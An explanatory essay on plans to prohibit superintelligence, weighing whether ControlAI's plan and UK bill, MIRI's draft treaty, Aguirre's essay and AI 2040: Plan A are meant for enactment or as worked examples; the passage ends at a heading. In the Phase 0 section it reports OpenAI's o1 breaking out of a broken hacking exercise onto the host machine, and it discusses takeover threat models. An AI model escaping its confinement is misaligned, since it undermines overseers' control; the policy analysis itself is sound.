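# Plans to prohibit superintelligence: meant to be enacted, or to change what politicians will consider?

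## The plans and the question of what they are for

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human abilities across most or all domains. Several leading AI companies are openly trying to build it, and since 2023 a small number of advocacy groups have published plans to stop them. These plans centre on a ban on developing superintelligence that would last for decades or until stated conditions are met. Some groups have written a complete treaty text or a draft Act of Parliament. In September 2026 legislators brought forward one bill for such a ban in the UK Parliament and another in the US Congress.

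Readers disagree about what these plans are for. Their purpose may be to get governments to enact them more or less as written. Or it may be only to show that someone can write a workable ban, or to let politicians discuss a ban without embarrassment. The purpose affects how to judge a plan, since a missing penalty is a serious fault in a bill but not in a petition.

### What the campaigners want to stop

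The campaigners define superintelligence differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The paper's authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence in several countries, sets a higher threshold of systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas sets a lower one. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily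 be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban using that definition could start restricting AI development years earlier than one using ControlAI's.

The case for a ban starts from how companies make AI. Engineers build a modern system by running an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, the model's weights, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read a goal off those numbers or edit one in by hand. Scher and colleagues argue that AI developers are not on track to make a superintelligence share human aims before they build one, and that people could not recover from the failure. They note that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around one in ten, while nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

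Other supporters worry about more than a machine takeover. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, thinks many of the dangers would remain even if engineers solved the control problem. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he expects a few companies to absorb much of the economy and warns that major powers will act if a rival is building a decisive weapon.

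Campaigners also distrusted AI companies' 2023 proposal to regulate themselves instead. Under a "responsible scaling policy", a company tests its own models for dangerous abilities and decides for itself when to stop. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) objected that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a model counts as safe until somebody shows that it is not. They added that a company could drop its policy whenever it judged that a competitor was creating too much risk.

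Scher and colleagues concede that their ban would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead in the technology, impose losses on industry and open some new routes to authoritarian rule. President Donald Trump, who rejects the premise of a ban, said in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins and that he meant to keep the United States ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

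### How a ban would measure and check AI development

Several of the plans limit computation, because the most capable systems need a great deal of it and inspectors can, in principle, count it. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Miotti and Wasil proposed forbidding training above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), which they estimated to be around the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later.

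The threshold of 10^24 operations is useful to a regulator because anyone who wants to cross it in a reasonable time has to gather a lot of expensive hardware in one place or link it together. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of the Nvidia H100 on which many companies trained their models in 2023 and 2024, would need about 32 years at full speed to reach the threshold. A thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

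Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, this mostly means finding out where the specialised chips are and what their owners are doing with them. Advocates think this is practical because only a handful of companies make these chips.

A threshold on computation can miss some systems, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. Several of the plans therefore also restrict precursors, which are resources, abilities or lines of research regarded as steps towards superintelligence. A recurring example is the use of AI to automate AI research.

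### The documents

The first of the plans appeared just before the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, a meeting of governments about the most advanced systems. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a partial ban, under which a single international laboratory, called MAGIC, would continue working above the limit while everyone else stopped. A year later, Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years.

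The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised, is far shorter. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that is not relaxed or lifted before scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025.

*AI 2040: Plan A* differs from the other plans because its authors want a slowdown. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, and propose that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan has six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

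The text of the British bill comes from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning he did not bring it on behalf of the government.

| Document | Author | Date | Form and length | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | Miotti and Wasil | 2023 | Policy paper with three main recommendations | Governments at the UK AI Safety Summit |
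| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | October 2024 | Full-length plan in three phases | Policymakers |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Essay of about 60 pages | General readers and governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | One sentence, with signatures | The public and governments |
| MIRI's example agreement | Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Report with a full treaty text and three further appendices | Governance researchers and future negotiators |
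| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Year-by-year scenario with more than a dozen supplements | US policymakers and the public |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | ControlAI, introduced by Alex Sobel | September 2026 | Draft Act of more than 20 sections | UK Parliament |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | September 2026 | Federal bill, with a one-page summary | US Congress |

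### Three roles

A blueprint is a plan its authors want governments to carry out largely as written. A worked example is also written out in full, but its authors want to show that somebody could design a ban, and do not expect anyone to adopt that particular text. A bare demand is a short call for a ban that does not say how to do it.

A blueprint fails if no government adopts it, and fails worse if a government does and developers then evade the ban. A worked example can succeed even if parliaments ignore it, but it fails if an engineer or a treaty lawyer finds that the design would not work. A bare demand includes no design, so it mainly needs many supporters and public attention, and it is open to the complaint that nobody knows how to deliver what it calls for.

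Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to that plan, cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, a plan written as a worked example could become a blueprint in a crisis, without anyone editing it. Scher and colleagues reason similarly when they write that leaders will need prepared measures once they decide to act. The blog post also describes Plan A as a wish list, a road map and a "floor", meaning a standard that voters can use to judge whatever a politician offers instead. Its writer has not settled on a single role for the plan, and may not need to.

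### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without serious political damage. Joseph Overton, who worked at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s to explain to donors what a think tank does. He arranged the possible policies on an issue from the least government involvement to the most, and observed that politicians who want to win the next election can support only part of that range and mostly stay within it. In Overton's view, think tanks and movements do their useful work by persuading the public, which moves the window. His colleagues at the Mackinac Center named the idea after him following his death in 2003.

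The public can favour a policy years before it enters the Overton window and a senator finds it safe, or worthwhile, to propose it. Miotti and Wasil cited YouGov polling from 2023, published by two groups that favour regulation, in which 74% of respondents thought that policy should prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) identifies Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, which he did in September 2026.

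A document in any of the three roles can change what politicians will consider. A bare demand with famous signatures makes the idea familiar, a worked example counters the objection that nobody knows how a ban would work, and a bill obliges other legislators to form an opinion. Knowing that an author wants to shift opinion therefore isn't enough to tell which kind of document they have written.

### Four signs of a plan's role

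The most visible sign of a plan's purpose is its audience and its choice of verbs. Miotti and Wasil write about what governments should do and what they should prohibit. They also grade the possible results of the 2023 summit as insufficient, adequate or excellent, reserving the top grade for a public acknowledgement of extinction risk together with a commitment to concrete limits. ControlAI's bill uses the verbs of a statute, in which a person "commits an offence" and the Secretary of State "must" make regulations. Aguirre writes mostly about what "we" should do, meaning humanity, which has no body that can pass laws on its behalf. Scher and colleagues describe their coalition of states in the present tense, as if it were already locating chips and sending inspectors, but then say they hope the agreement can serve as an end goal, a mixture typical of a worked example.

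Another clue to whether a plan is meant to be enacted is whether it names an actor with the power to carry it out. The Statement names nobody. Scher and colleagues name the two actors that matter most, the United States and China, but say in the same report that the political will does not yet exist. Kokotajlo is as frank about Plan A, telling Axios that it is still good to recommend what would be good, even to an audience that is probably not going to listen. Naming the right actor is weak evidence that a plan is meant to be enacted when its proponents do not expect that actor to act.

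A third test is whether the text could work as law, so that courts could apply it and officials would know what to do as soon as it took effect. ControlAI's draft comes close. It provides for life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It also contains drafting errors. The section on penalties for ignoring official precautions refers to an offence in section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9), and a subsection that explains when an AI system acts with "material autonomy" refers to itself. A parliamentary drafter would correct these quickly, and the version that Sobel introduced may not contain them. Somebody who wanted only publicity could have written a much shorter text. But legal form does not settle whether a plan is meant to be enacted, because MIRI's team also wrote a complete treaty and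 labelled it an example.

How people act after publishing a plan, especially under criticism, often reveals more about its purpose than the text does. People who want a blueprint enacted lobby for it, repair the clauses that critics attack and accept a smaller version when the large one stalls. After *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI set itself two steps: design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process. The British bill came out of that campaign. Casar has begun to look for a smaller version. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), he called in November 2026 for a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that improves itself, which he thought might win some Republicans. People who offer a plan as a worked example are more likely to treat an objection as a design problem and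 to say that negotiators can change the numbers, as Scher and colleagues do of their thresholds.

The signs can conflict, most sharply over the bills. The British bill is a blueprint in its drafting and its verbs, but it is a private member's bill. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that governments rarely give such bills the parliamentary time they need, so few become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that members often propose them to raise awareness of an issue. The American bill faces "long odds" in a Republican Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Using a private member's bill in Britain cannot show that the sponsors wanted only attention, because a campaign that badly wanted the law but had no minister willing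 to sponsor it would have used one too.

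## The case that the plans are programmes to be enacted

ControlAI is the most explicit of these groups about wanting governments to carry out its plan. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path*, which it released in October 2024, calls the proposals "intended for action by policymakers" and says that countries should implement the first batch immediately. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, went through the plan that month in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024), and ended by asking listeners to help turn it into laws that could pass in their own countries.

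ControlAI begins its plan by assuming that AI threatens human extinction. It then asks what response would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together rather than one imposing its will on the rest. Its answer has three phases, numbered 0 to 2.

### Phase 0: no superintelligence for 20 years

In Phase 0, countries would pass laws and set up regulators to stop anybody from building AI that people cannot control. ControlAI combines licences for large systems with rules about what any AI system may do, because a limit on training computation misses gains from better algorithms and from using more computation after training. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that computation is only a proxy for how capable a system is, though the best one available.

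One of these rules forbids AIs from improving other AIs. ControlAI applies it only to what it calls found systems, meaning AI that a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, not software that a person writes. Miotti's example of a clear breach was GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. A company could still use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips, and courts would settle the cases in between. Some early readers found the rule too onerous. ControlAI considers it essential because a system that could redesign itself at machine speed could get round every other limit.

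For the same reason, ControlAI would ban systems that can break out of the computer or network in which a developer has confined them. Miotti's example was a test OpenAI had reported a month earlier, in which its o1 model attempted a broken hacking exercise. The model gained access to the machine running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It crossed one of the boundaries confining it but never left the server.

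ControlAI also wants to prohibit "unbounded" AIs, whose developers cannot say in advance what the systems will be able to do. AI companies would have to work out a system's dangerous abilities before building it, much as engineers work out how much traffic a bridge can bear. That is fairly easy for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it produces only protein structures, but much harder for a general chatbot. Miotti suggested that a developer worried about chemical weapons might show that the training data contained no chemistry.

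The licensing system has a backstop for algorithmic breakthroughs. Regulators would give AI systems the same tasks as remote workers, and treat any system that outperformed the workers as if it had crossed the compute threshold.

The 20-year target is partly a drafting device. Miotti called it a "forcing function" because it made ControlAI go through the measures and ask whether, together, they would hold for that long. He compared this to working through a mathematical proof. He chose 20 years because governments are slow to build institutions and reach agreements, and because scientists need time to lay the foundations for safe AI. ControlAI estimated that superintelligence could arrive in 3 to 15 years, so the target is longer than its slowest forecast.

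According to the executive summary of *A Narrow Path*, these measures should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years "with correct execution". That condition makes the claim hard to refute by experience, because if somebody built a superintelligence in the eighth year, ControlAI could blame bad enforcement rather than the design. But critics can test the claim in advance by looking for a way to build superintelligence without breaking the rules. One reader tried almost at once, arguing in the comments under the summary that regulators who monitor large data centres cannot easily block progress in algorithms. A campaigner who wanted only a slogan would have had no reason to invite that kind of criticism.

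### Phase 1: an agreement that lasts

National laws would soon weaken if other countries ignored them, so Phase 1 aims for an international system that can survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers. Miotti models it on the nuclear regime. An International AI Safety Commission, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of computing hardware and check that each country was licensing its developers and enforcing the safety rules. Countries would also inspect each other.

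ControlAI would cap the computing power of any single data centre as well as the size of a training run. Inspectors could then calculate a breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a cheat would need to get from permitted equipment to the forbidden result. ControlAI's later brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would require a licence for data centres that perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which is roughly a hundred chips of the H100 class, and for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A data centre just below the first limit would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the second. Ten such centres could do it in about four months if they were linked without delay. In reply to the worry that centres could be linked in this way, Miotti said that training across distant sites is inefficient for now, and that countries would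 have to impose sanctions on anyone who tried it.

Countries that joined would also benefit from a joint laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). It would do more advanced research than private companies could, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets, and member states would share whatever it had proved safe. The interviewer doubted that a country such as Nigeria would see much of this, since many of the discoveries would also be useful for doing harm. Miotti accepted the problem and said that some results might go only to member governments.

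He argued for acting early to stop the most dangerous systems from spreading, because once they had spread, governments could keep order only by watching everybody. Controls on a few large facilities, he argued, need not intrude on private life.

### Phase 2: AI as a tool

In Phase 2, scientists would develop transformative AI, which could automate much human work while staying under human control. Even then, superintelligence would not be the goal. Miotti wants researchers to work out how to measure intelligence first, as earlier scientists had to do with temperature. Regulators could then identify the level at which a system becomes too powerful and stop well short of it. The interviewer pointed out that engineers built steam engines before anyone had a full theory of them. Miotti answered that people can learn from a factory explosion, but not from a disaster that kills everyone.

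Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* has rules that a parliament could adapt, and Phase 1 has named institutions with duties, but Phase 2 is mostly a research agenda. Miotti said that ControlAI does not have all the answers about how to share the wealth or which decisions people should keep for themselves, and ControlAI also concedes in its summary that nobody has a full solution. So the case for reading the plan as a blueprint is strong for Phase 0 and weaker for the later phases. Even for Phase 0, ControlAI expects the wording to change, though it wants governments to adopt the measures.

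### What ControlAI kept from 2023

Much of the plan comes from the policy paper that Miotti and Wasil wrote a year earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which appeared a month after that paper, is an attempt to put one of its main ideas into legal form, as a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

| Element | Miotti and Wasil, 2023 | ControlAI's plan and briefs, 2024–25 |
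|---|---|---|
| International laboratory | MAGIC, the only place allowed to work above the cap | GUARD, with security rules and shared benefits |
| International enforcement | Also the job of MAGIC | Separate International AI Safety Commission |
| Limit on training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation of smaller but still dangerous systems | Licence above 10^25 FLOP, with bans on particular abilities |
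| Burden of proof | Developers must show that a critical system is safe | Developers must make a safety case |
| Emergencies | A "kill switch" for regulators, with regular drills | A national board that can order a shutdown |
| Duration | Until there is compelling evidence that MAGIC can build powerful AI safely | At least 20 years |

The biggest change is in the limit on training. Under the 2023 proposal, no company could legally have trained a model above the cap. Under the later brief, a company can apply for a licence to train above a threshold ten times as high, and the outright bans apply to what the system can do. National regulators that issue licences are familiar, and a parliament can create one without waiting for the rest of the world. This change makes more sense if ControlAI was trying to get a law passed, because a group that only wanted to shift the debate had less reason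 to give up the simpler demand.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI began campaigning for these measures in 2025 with the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). Its two steps are to design the policies and then to convince everyone who matters in the democratic process to take a position on them. ControlAI wants individual countries to legislate first, which would build the consensus and pressure for a treaty. Any citizen or organisation can join without asking permission. The group first tried this approach with British parliamentarians, and within three months more than 20 of them, from several parties, had supported the campaign.

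ControlAI prepared versions of its brief for particular legislatures. The British version would turn the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, into a regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the American version, ControlAI proposes a commission whose members serve staggered terms and come in roughly equal numbers from the two parties, and suggests funding it with fees from the companies it regulates. In a footnote on which department might house the agency, ControlAI rules out the Department of Defense, because legal restrictions concerning US persons would make it hard for the agency to deal with American AI companies. Few people besides congressional staff would be interested in these details, so they are better evidence that ControlAI wants a law than its own statements about its aims.

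The group set out its reasoning in ControlAI's *Designing the DIP*, which gives four tests of a good plan:

- **Strategic.** The plan deals with the whole problem, so that carrying it out successfully would solve it.
- **Public.** Its supporters say openly what they believe and what they are trying to do. ControlAI complains that many people who feared extinction from AI discussed it among themselves for years and played it down in front of governments.
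- **Scalable.** More people and money make it work better. A plan to place trusted people in powerful jobs fails this test, because there are few such jobs and allies end up competing for them.
- **Democratic.** It works through elected institutions. ControlAI's counterexample is Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which it accuses of trying to put AI in the hands of a few people whom the funder considers responsible.

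Three of the tests concern how people campaign, and a campaign for a single sentence could pass them. Only the strategic test requires a worked-out policy. ControlAI says the tests guided its design of the DIP, which unsurprisingly passes all four.

### Why ControlAI thinks detection is not enough

ControlAI's main example of a plan that fails the strategic test is the work of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. As ControlAI describes it, METR develops tests, improves them, hopes that they will one day detect something very dangerous, and then tells a government or a company, which takes some unspecified action. Even if METR did all of this perfectly, the company could ignore the report and keep building. The plan leaves the hardest part to somebody else, and if every organisation plans in the same way, nobody will do it. ControlAI makes the same complaint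 about research into the inner workings of AI models and about writing more papers on AI governance.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one against running them. Before the regulator ControlAI proposes could enforce anything, it would have to find out whether a system can escape its environment and how it compares with remote workers, which would mean doing much of what METR does. ControlAI's British brief would connect testing to enforcement by giving an existing institute the power to stop what it finds.

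The DIP also depends on other people at its last stage. ControlAI says that if the plan succeeds, countries will ban superintelligence development, with an international agreement to enforce the ban. The campaigners' part ends when officials and lawmakers take a position, and others must still pass the law and negotiate the treaty. ControlAI can fairly reply that it is lawmakers' job to legislate, while nobody has the job of acting on a worrying test result. That is a real difference, but the argument still assumes that lawmakers who have declared their support will commit money and political capital to the ban.

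### Alfour's argument against the Overton window

Many people who work on AI policy would say the weak point is that politicians cannot yet risk supporting a ban, so a campaign should begin with something milder. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the DIP, rejects that advice in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He says that before the campaign started, several experts warned ControlAI that binding regulation, extinction and superintelligence were too far outside the Overton window, and some recommended that it work on current issues instead. ControlAI went ahead, and within little more than a year it had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, of whom 112 had backed the campaign, though critics dispute how much that support matters.

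Alfour's explanation is that most politicians had no settled view for anyone to overcome, because they had never heard of superintelligence or of what it would take to prevent it. He describes political work as a pipeline with four steps:

1. **Attention.** ControlAI buys advertisements to reach the public and sends cold emails to politicians.
2. **Information.** It publishes explanations for lay readers and briefs politicians in person.
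3. **Persuasion.** People come to care about the problem.
4. **Action.** Each person does something about it that is within their power.

ControlAI puts almost no effort into the third step, which Alfour considers the easiest. Lawmakers already care whether they and everyone else stay alive, so they need little persuading once they have the facts. The hard parts are getting a busy lawmaker's attention, explaining the situation, and finding something useful for that lawmaker to do, since most have little power to act alone.

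On this view, policy organisations should not talk about the Overton window until they have told lawmakers about extinction risk and seen how they respond. Alfour also believes that such talk does harm by giving people a respectable reason to keep quiet. The "Spectre" of the title is a pattern in which the AI safety community always finds an alternative to telling the public and politicians about the danger. Engineers can join a company's safety team or an organisation that tests models, and policy specialists can work at think tanks that rarely mention extinction. Each choice is easy to defend, but together they leave the public uninformed. Alfour also criticises ControlAI's own past, because it worked on several short campaigns, including one about deepfakes, before settling on superintelligence.

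The British campaign does show that some advisers misjudged what lawmakers would sign. It doesn't refute the concept of the Overton window, because signing a statement is unlikely to hurt a politician much at the next election. Several readers raised this. One distinguished actions that need only attention and information, such as signing a vague statement, from actions that prevent companies from making a lot of money, which would require lawmakers to accept the whole worldview behind the demand. Alfour replied that the aim is a sequence of public political acts, each harder and more important than the last. If that works, the later acts will show whether persuasion is really the easy part. In February 2026, the acts Alfour could point to were signatures and two debates in the House of Lords. An outside analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the work with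 eight other British campaigns and found it highly cost-effective, but it measured how fast ControlAI recruited lawmakers, which is the early part of the sequence.

Alfour thinks campaigners may be justified in turning to political tactics and "practical compromises" once every politician has heard the case.

### Whether the campaign needs a detailed plan

The first three steps of the pipeline don't depend on *A Narrow Path*. The evidence that Alfour shows lawmakers most often is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The parliamentarians in ControlAI's pilot recognised the risk and supported binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. They could have done so without having heard of GUARD or the 20-year target, so their support is little evidence of whether they would vote for the plan. A campaign with a demand and no plan might have won the same signatures.

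Detail starts to matter when a lawmaker asks what to do next. A would-be sponsor needs the text of a bill, and a minister will ask who would run the regulator and which companies would need a licence. ControlAI had answers ready because it wrote the plan first, then turned it into national briefs and draft bills. Alfour also counts policy solutions among the things lawmakers need to know about, which is a reason to have at least an outline before the first meeting.

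The two defences of the DIP therefore need different amounts of detail. A campaign without a full policy would fail ControlAI's own strategic test, since nobody could say whether the laws it wanted would stop superintelligence. But the method Alfour describes for winning over politicians would work nearly as well with a page of demands. Someone could accept everything Alfour says about the Overton window and still think the length of *A Narrow Path* contributed little to ControlAI's success so far.

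### A reader's check of the introduction

A commenter on a forum summary of *A Narrow Path* checked the factual claims in the plan's introduction one by one, noting whether each had a reliable source or some reasoning behind it. The commenter used a scale, popular on the forum, that separates statements meant to describe the world from statements meant to make people believe or do something, or to show which group the speaker belongs to.

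Two of the four claims failed the commenter's check. For its claim that recent history shows people can create AI that rivals humanity, ControlAI cited a March 2023 article by somebody who had given ChatGPT an IQ test. It gave no source for its claim that superintelligence might cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The commenter thought the first claim was probably true and the second might be, and objected only to the support. The claims that passed were that companies say superintelligence is a matter of when rather than if, and that world leaders, scientists and industry figures have acknowledged the risk. Another reader disputed the claim about companies, because the sources used words such as "possibility" and "could", and because one of them was an essay that an Anthropic employee had written in a personal capacity.

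The commenter concluded that the introduction was meant to persuade rather than inform, but added that this was about normal for writing on AI policy. Another reader replied that a missing reference does not prove that a writer was indifferent to the truth. Either way, the result is weak evidence of whether ControlAI wants its plan enacted, because people write persuasively whether they want a law passed or only want to change the conversation. It is stronger evidence against treating the document as a worked example, since a design meant to convince specialists needs sources they will accept.

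The commenter also stopped before the three phases, which contain the proposals. Mistakes there would matter more to a legislator, and the American brief has one. ControlAI meant to forbid any AI system for which nobody can make a robust safety case, but a stray negative reverses the rule, so the printed version allows only systems for which nobody can make one. The British brief states the rule correctly.

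## The case that the plans are worked examples

ControlAI wrote rules that it hoped parliaments would pass. Researchers at MIRI wrote an entire treaty and told readers in the introduction that no government was about to adopt it. Their reasons for finishing it anyway were similar to those the AI Futures Project gave for publishing *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### MIRI's two drafts

MIRI has published two versions of its treaty. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The text opens with a disclaimer that the drafters are "not policymakers" and do not know international law well. They offer it to illustrate provisions that governments might find useful. They expect governments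 to split the contents between several treaties, as happened with nuclear weapons, and to have experts review all of it. Many of the numbers are guesses, which the drafters kept to make the text feel more concrete.

The second version is in the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues, who hoped it would give researchers and policymakers a direction to work in. MIRI says on its website that members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals, so at least some likely readers could introduce legislation.

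The versions differ most over who is in charge. The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all member states and a council of 15. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the conference elects the other ten, and most questions need only a majority. In the report, the council starts with the United States and China, and either can block a decision. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power over AI lies. Their commentary still refers to the older design's International Superintelligence Agency, which the newer treaty never creates.

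MIRI's advice on small steps also changed. The book did not recommend starting with measures short of a halt, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand. Scher and colleagues still want the halt but added a staged route to it.

### How the agreement would work

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States halted development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that attracts other states with security and access to AI hardware, and that can impose sanctions on those that stay out.

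The two-member council sets policy. A technical body does the daily work, and its director can change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Each member state promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows where the point of no return lies, members must also prevent activities that "materially advance" towards it. The treaty defines superintelligence differently from the report's introduction, as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test for that safely, so the draft includes a legal presumption that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

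The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over the training code and data, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had publicly released the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall those models, so the treaty leaves them in use but caps how much further they may be trained.

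Members would then have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and register it at a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. This threshold fits the limits on training, since 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, on fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency.

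Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. The whole council would have to agree to any sale of chip-making machinery, because a country might otherwise join, build factories and then leave.

To check what the chips are doing, as well as where they are, inspectors would work inside the data centres, measure power use and rerun a sample of the jobs that operators declared. One method would be to allow only slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could keep serving existing models but could not train new ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

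The most contentious part is the ban on some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's amount. After four years at that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model that would have taken about 8 × 10^25 when the treaty began. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit and would eventually be policing ordinary computers. The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites and on faster AI chips. Officials would sort this research into work that may continue under supervision and work that nobody may fund, teach or publish. Medical diagnosis and other specific applications would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think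 checking compliance would be possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

If a country cheated, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its project by other means. The treaty includes a process for settling disputes, which is meant to make such action rarer.

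The staged path, set out in an appendix, begins with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds more demanding obligations as political support grows, until the full agreement is in force. Scher and colleagues argue that arms control has usually developed this way. In their notes they consider a faster sequence for registering chips, in which governments would cover data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. They acknowledge that this would give states more time to hide the remaining chips.

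### Treaty text and commentary

Only the preamble and the numbered articles are written as treaty text. The body of the report describes in ordinary prose how a coalition might operate. Passages on historical precedent and notes defending particular choices appear between the articles. Even the articles use square brackets to mark definitions and procedures, including the exact definition of an AI chip, that are left to annexes nobody has written yet.

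| Article | What member states would do | Precedent in the commentary |
|---|---|---|
| I | Prevent superintelligence and steps towards it | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; protocol on blinding laser weapons |
| IV | Ban large training runs and supervise medium ones | 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests |
| V | Register AI chips and gather them at declared sites | START I, the 1991 US–Soviet arms treaty, whose parties exchanged maps of weapons sites |
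| VI | Track chips from the factory | Thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants under a 1987 treaty |
| VII | Let inspectors check what chips are doing | More than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites |
| VIII | Ban or supervise some AI research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the start |

Scher and colleagues write that a precedent shows governments can carry out a measure, but not that the measure will achieve its aim. Some of the precedents are also weaker than the articles of the agreement they accompany. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could weigh and scan vehicles leaving a missile plant but could not enter the plant, whereas the AI agreement would put foreign inspectors in data centres. The laser protocol forbids countries to use or transfer the weapons, but does not ban building prototypes. American courts have never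 settled whether the 1946 law is constitutional when applied to secret information that private researchers create themselves.

### Aguirre's example

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also has an appendix with an "example implementation", which is much shorter and contains no treaty articles. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run above a set limit. American officials would urge other countries to do the same and warn them that the pause might end if they refused. Regulators would then register large runs and require chipmakers to build in controls that would shut down a large cluster unless it regularly received outside permission. After that, the United States, China and the other countries that make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty and set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms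 improved, or raise it if that became safe.

The two examples depend on different political conditions. MIRI's agreement requires Washington and Beijing to be worried at the same time, which Scher and colleagues said was not the case in mid-2025. They expect leaders to act once those leaders understand the danger. Aguirre's plan requires one worried American administration to move first and then persuade other countries that stopping is in their own interest, since no country could be sure of controlling what it built. He presents this as one possible way to impose a limit and leaves open whether governments will choose it.

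### Plan A as a worked example
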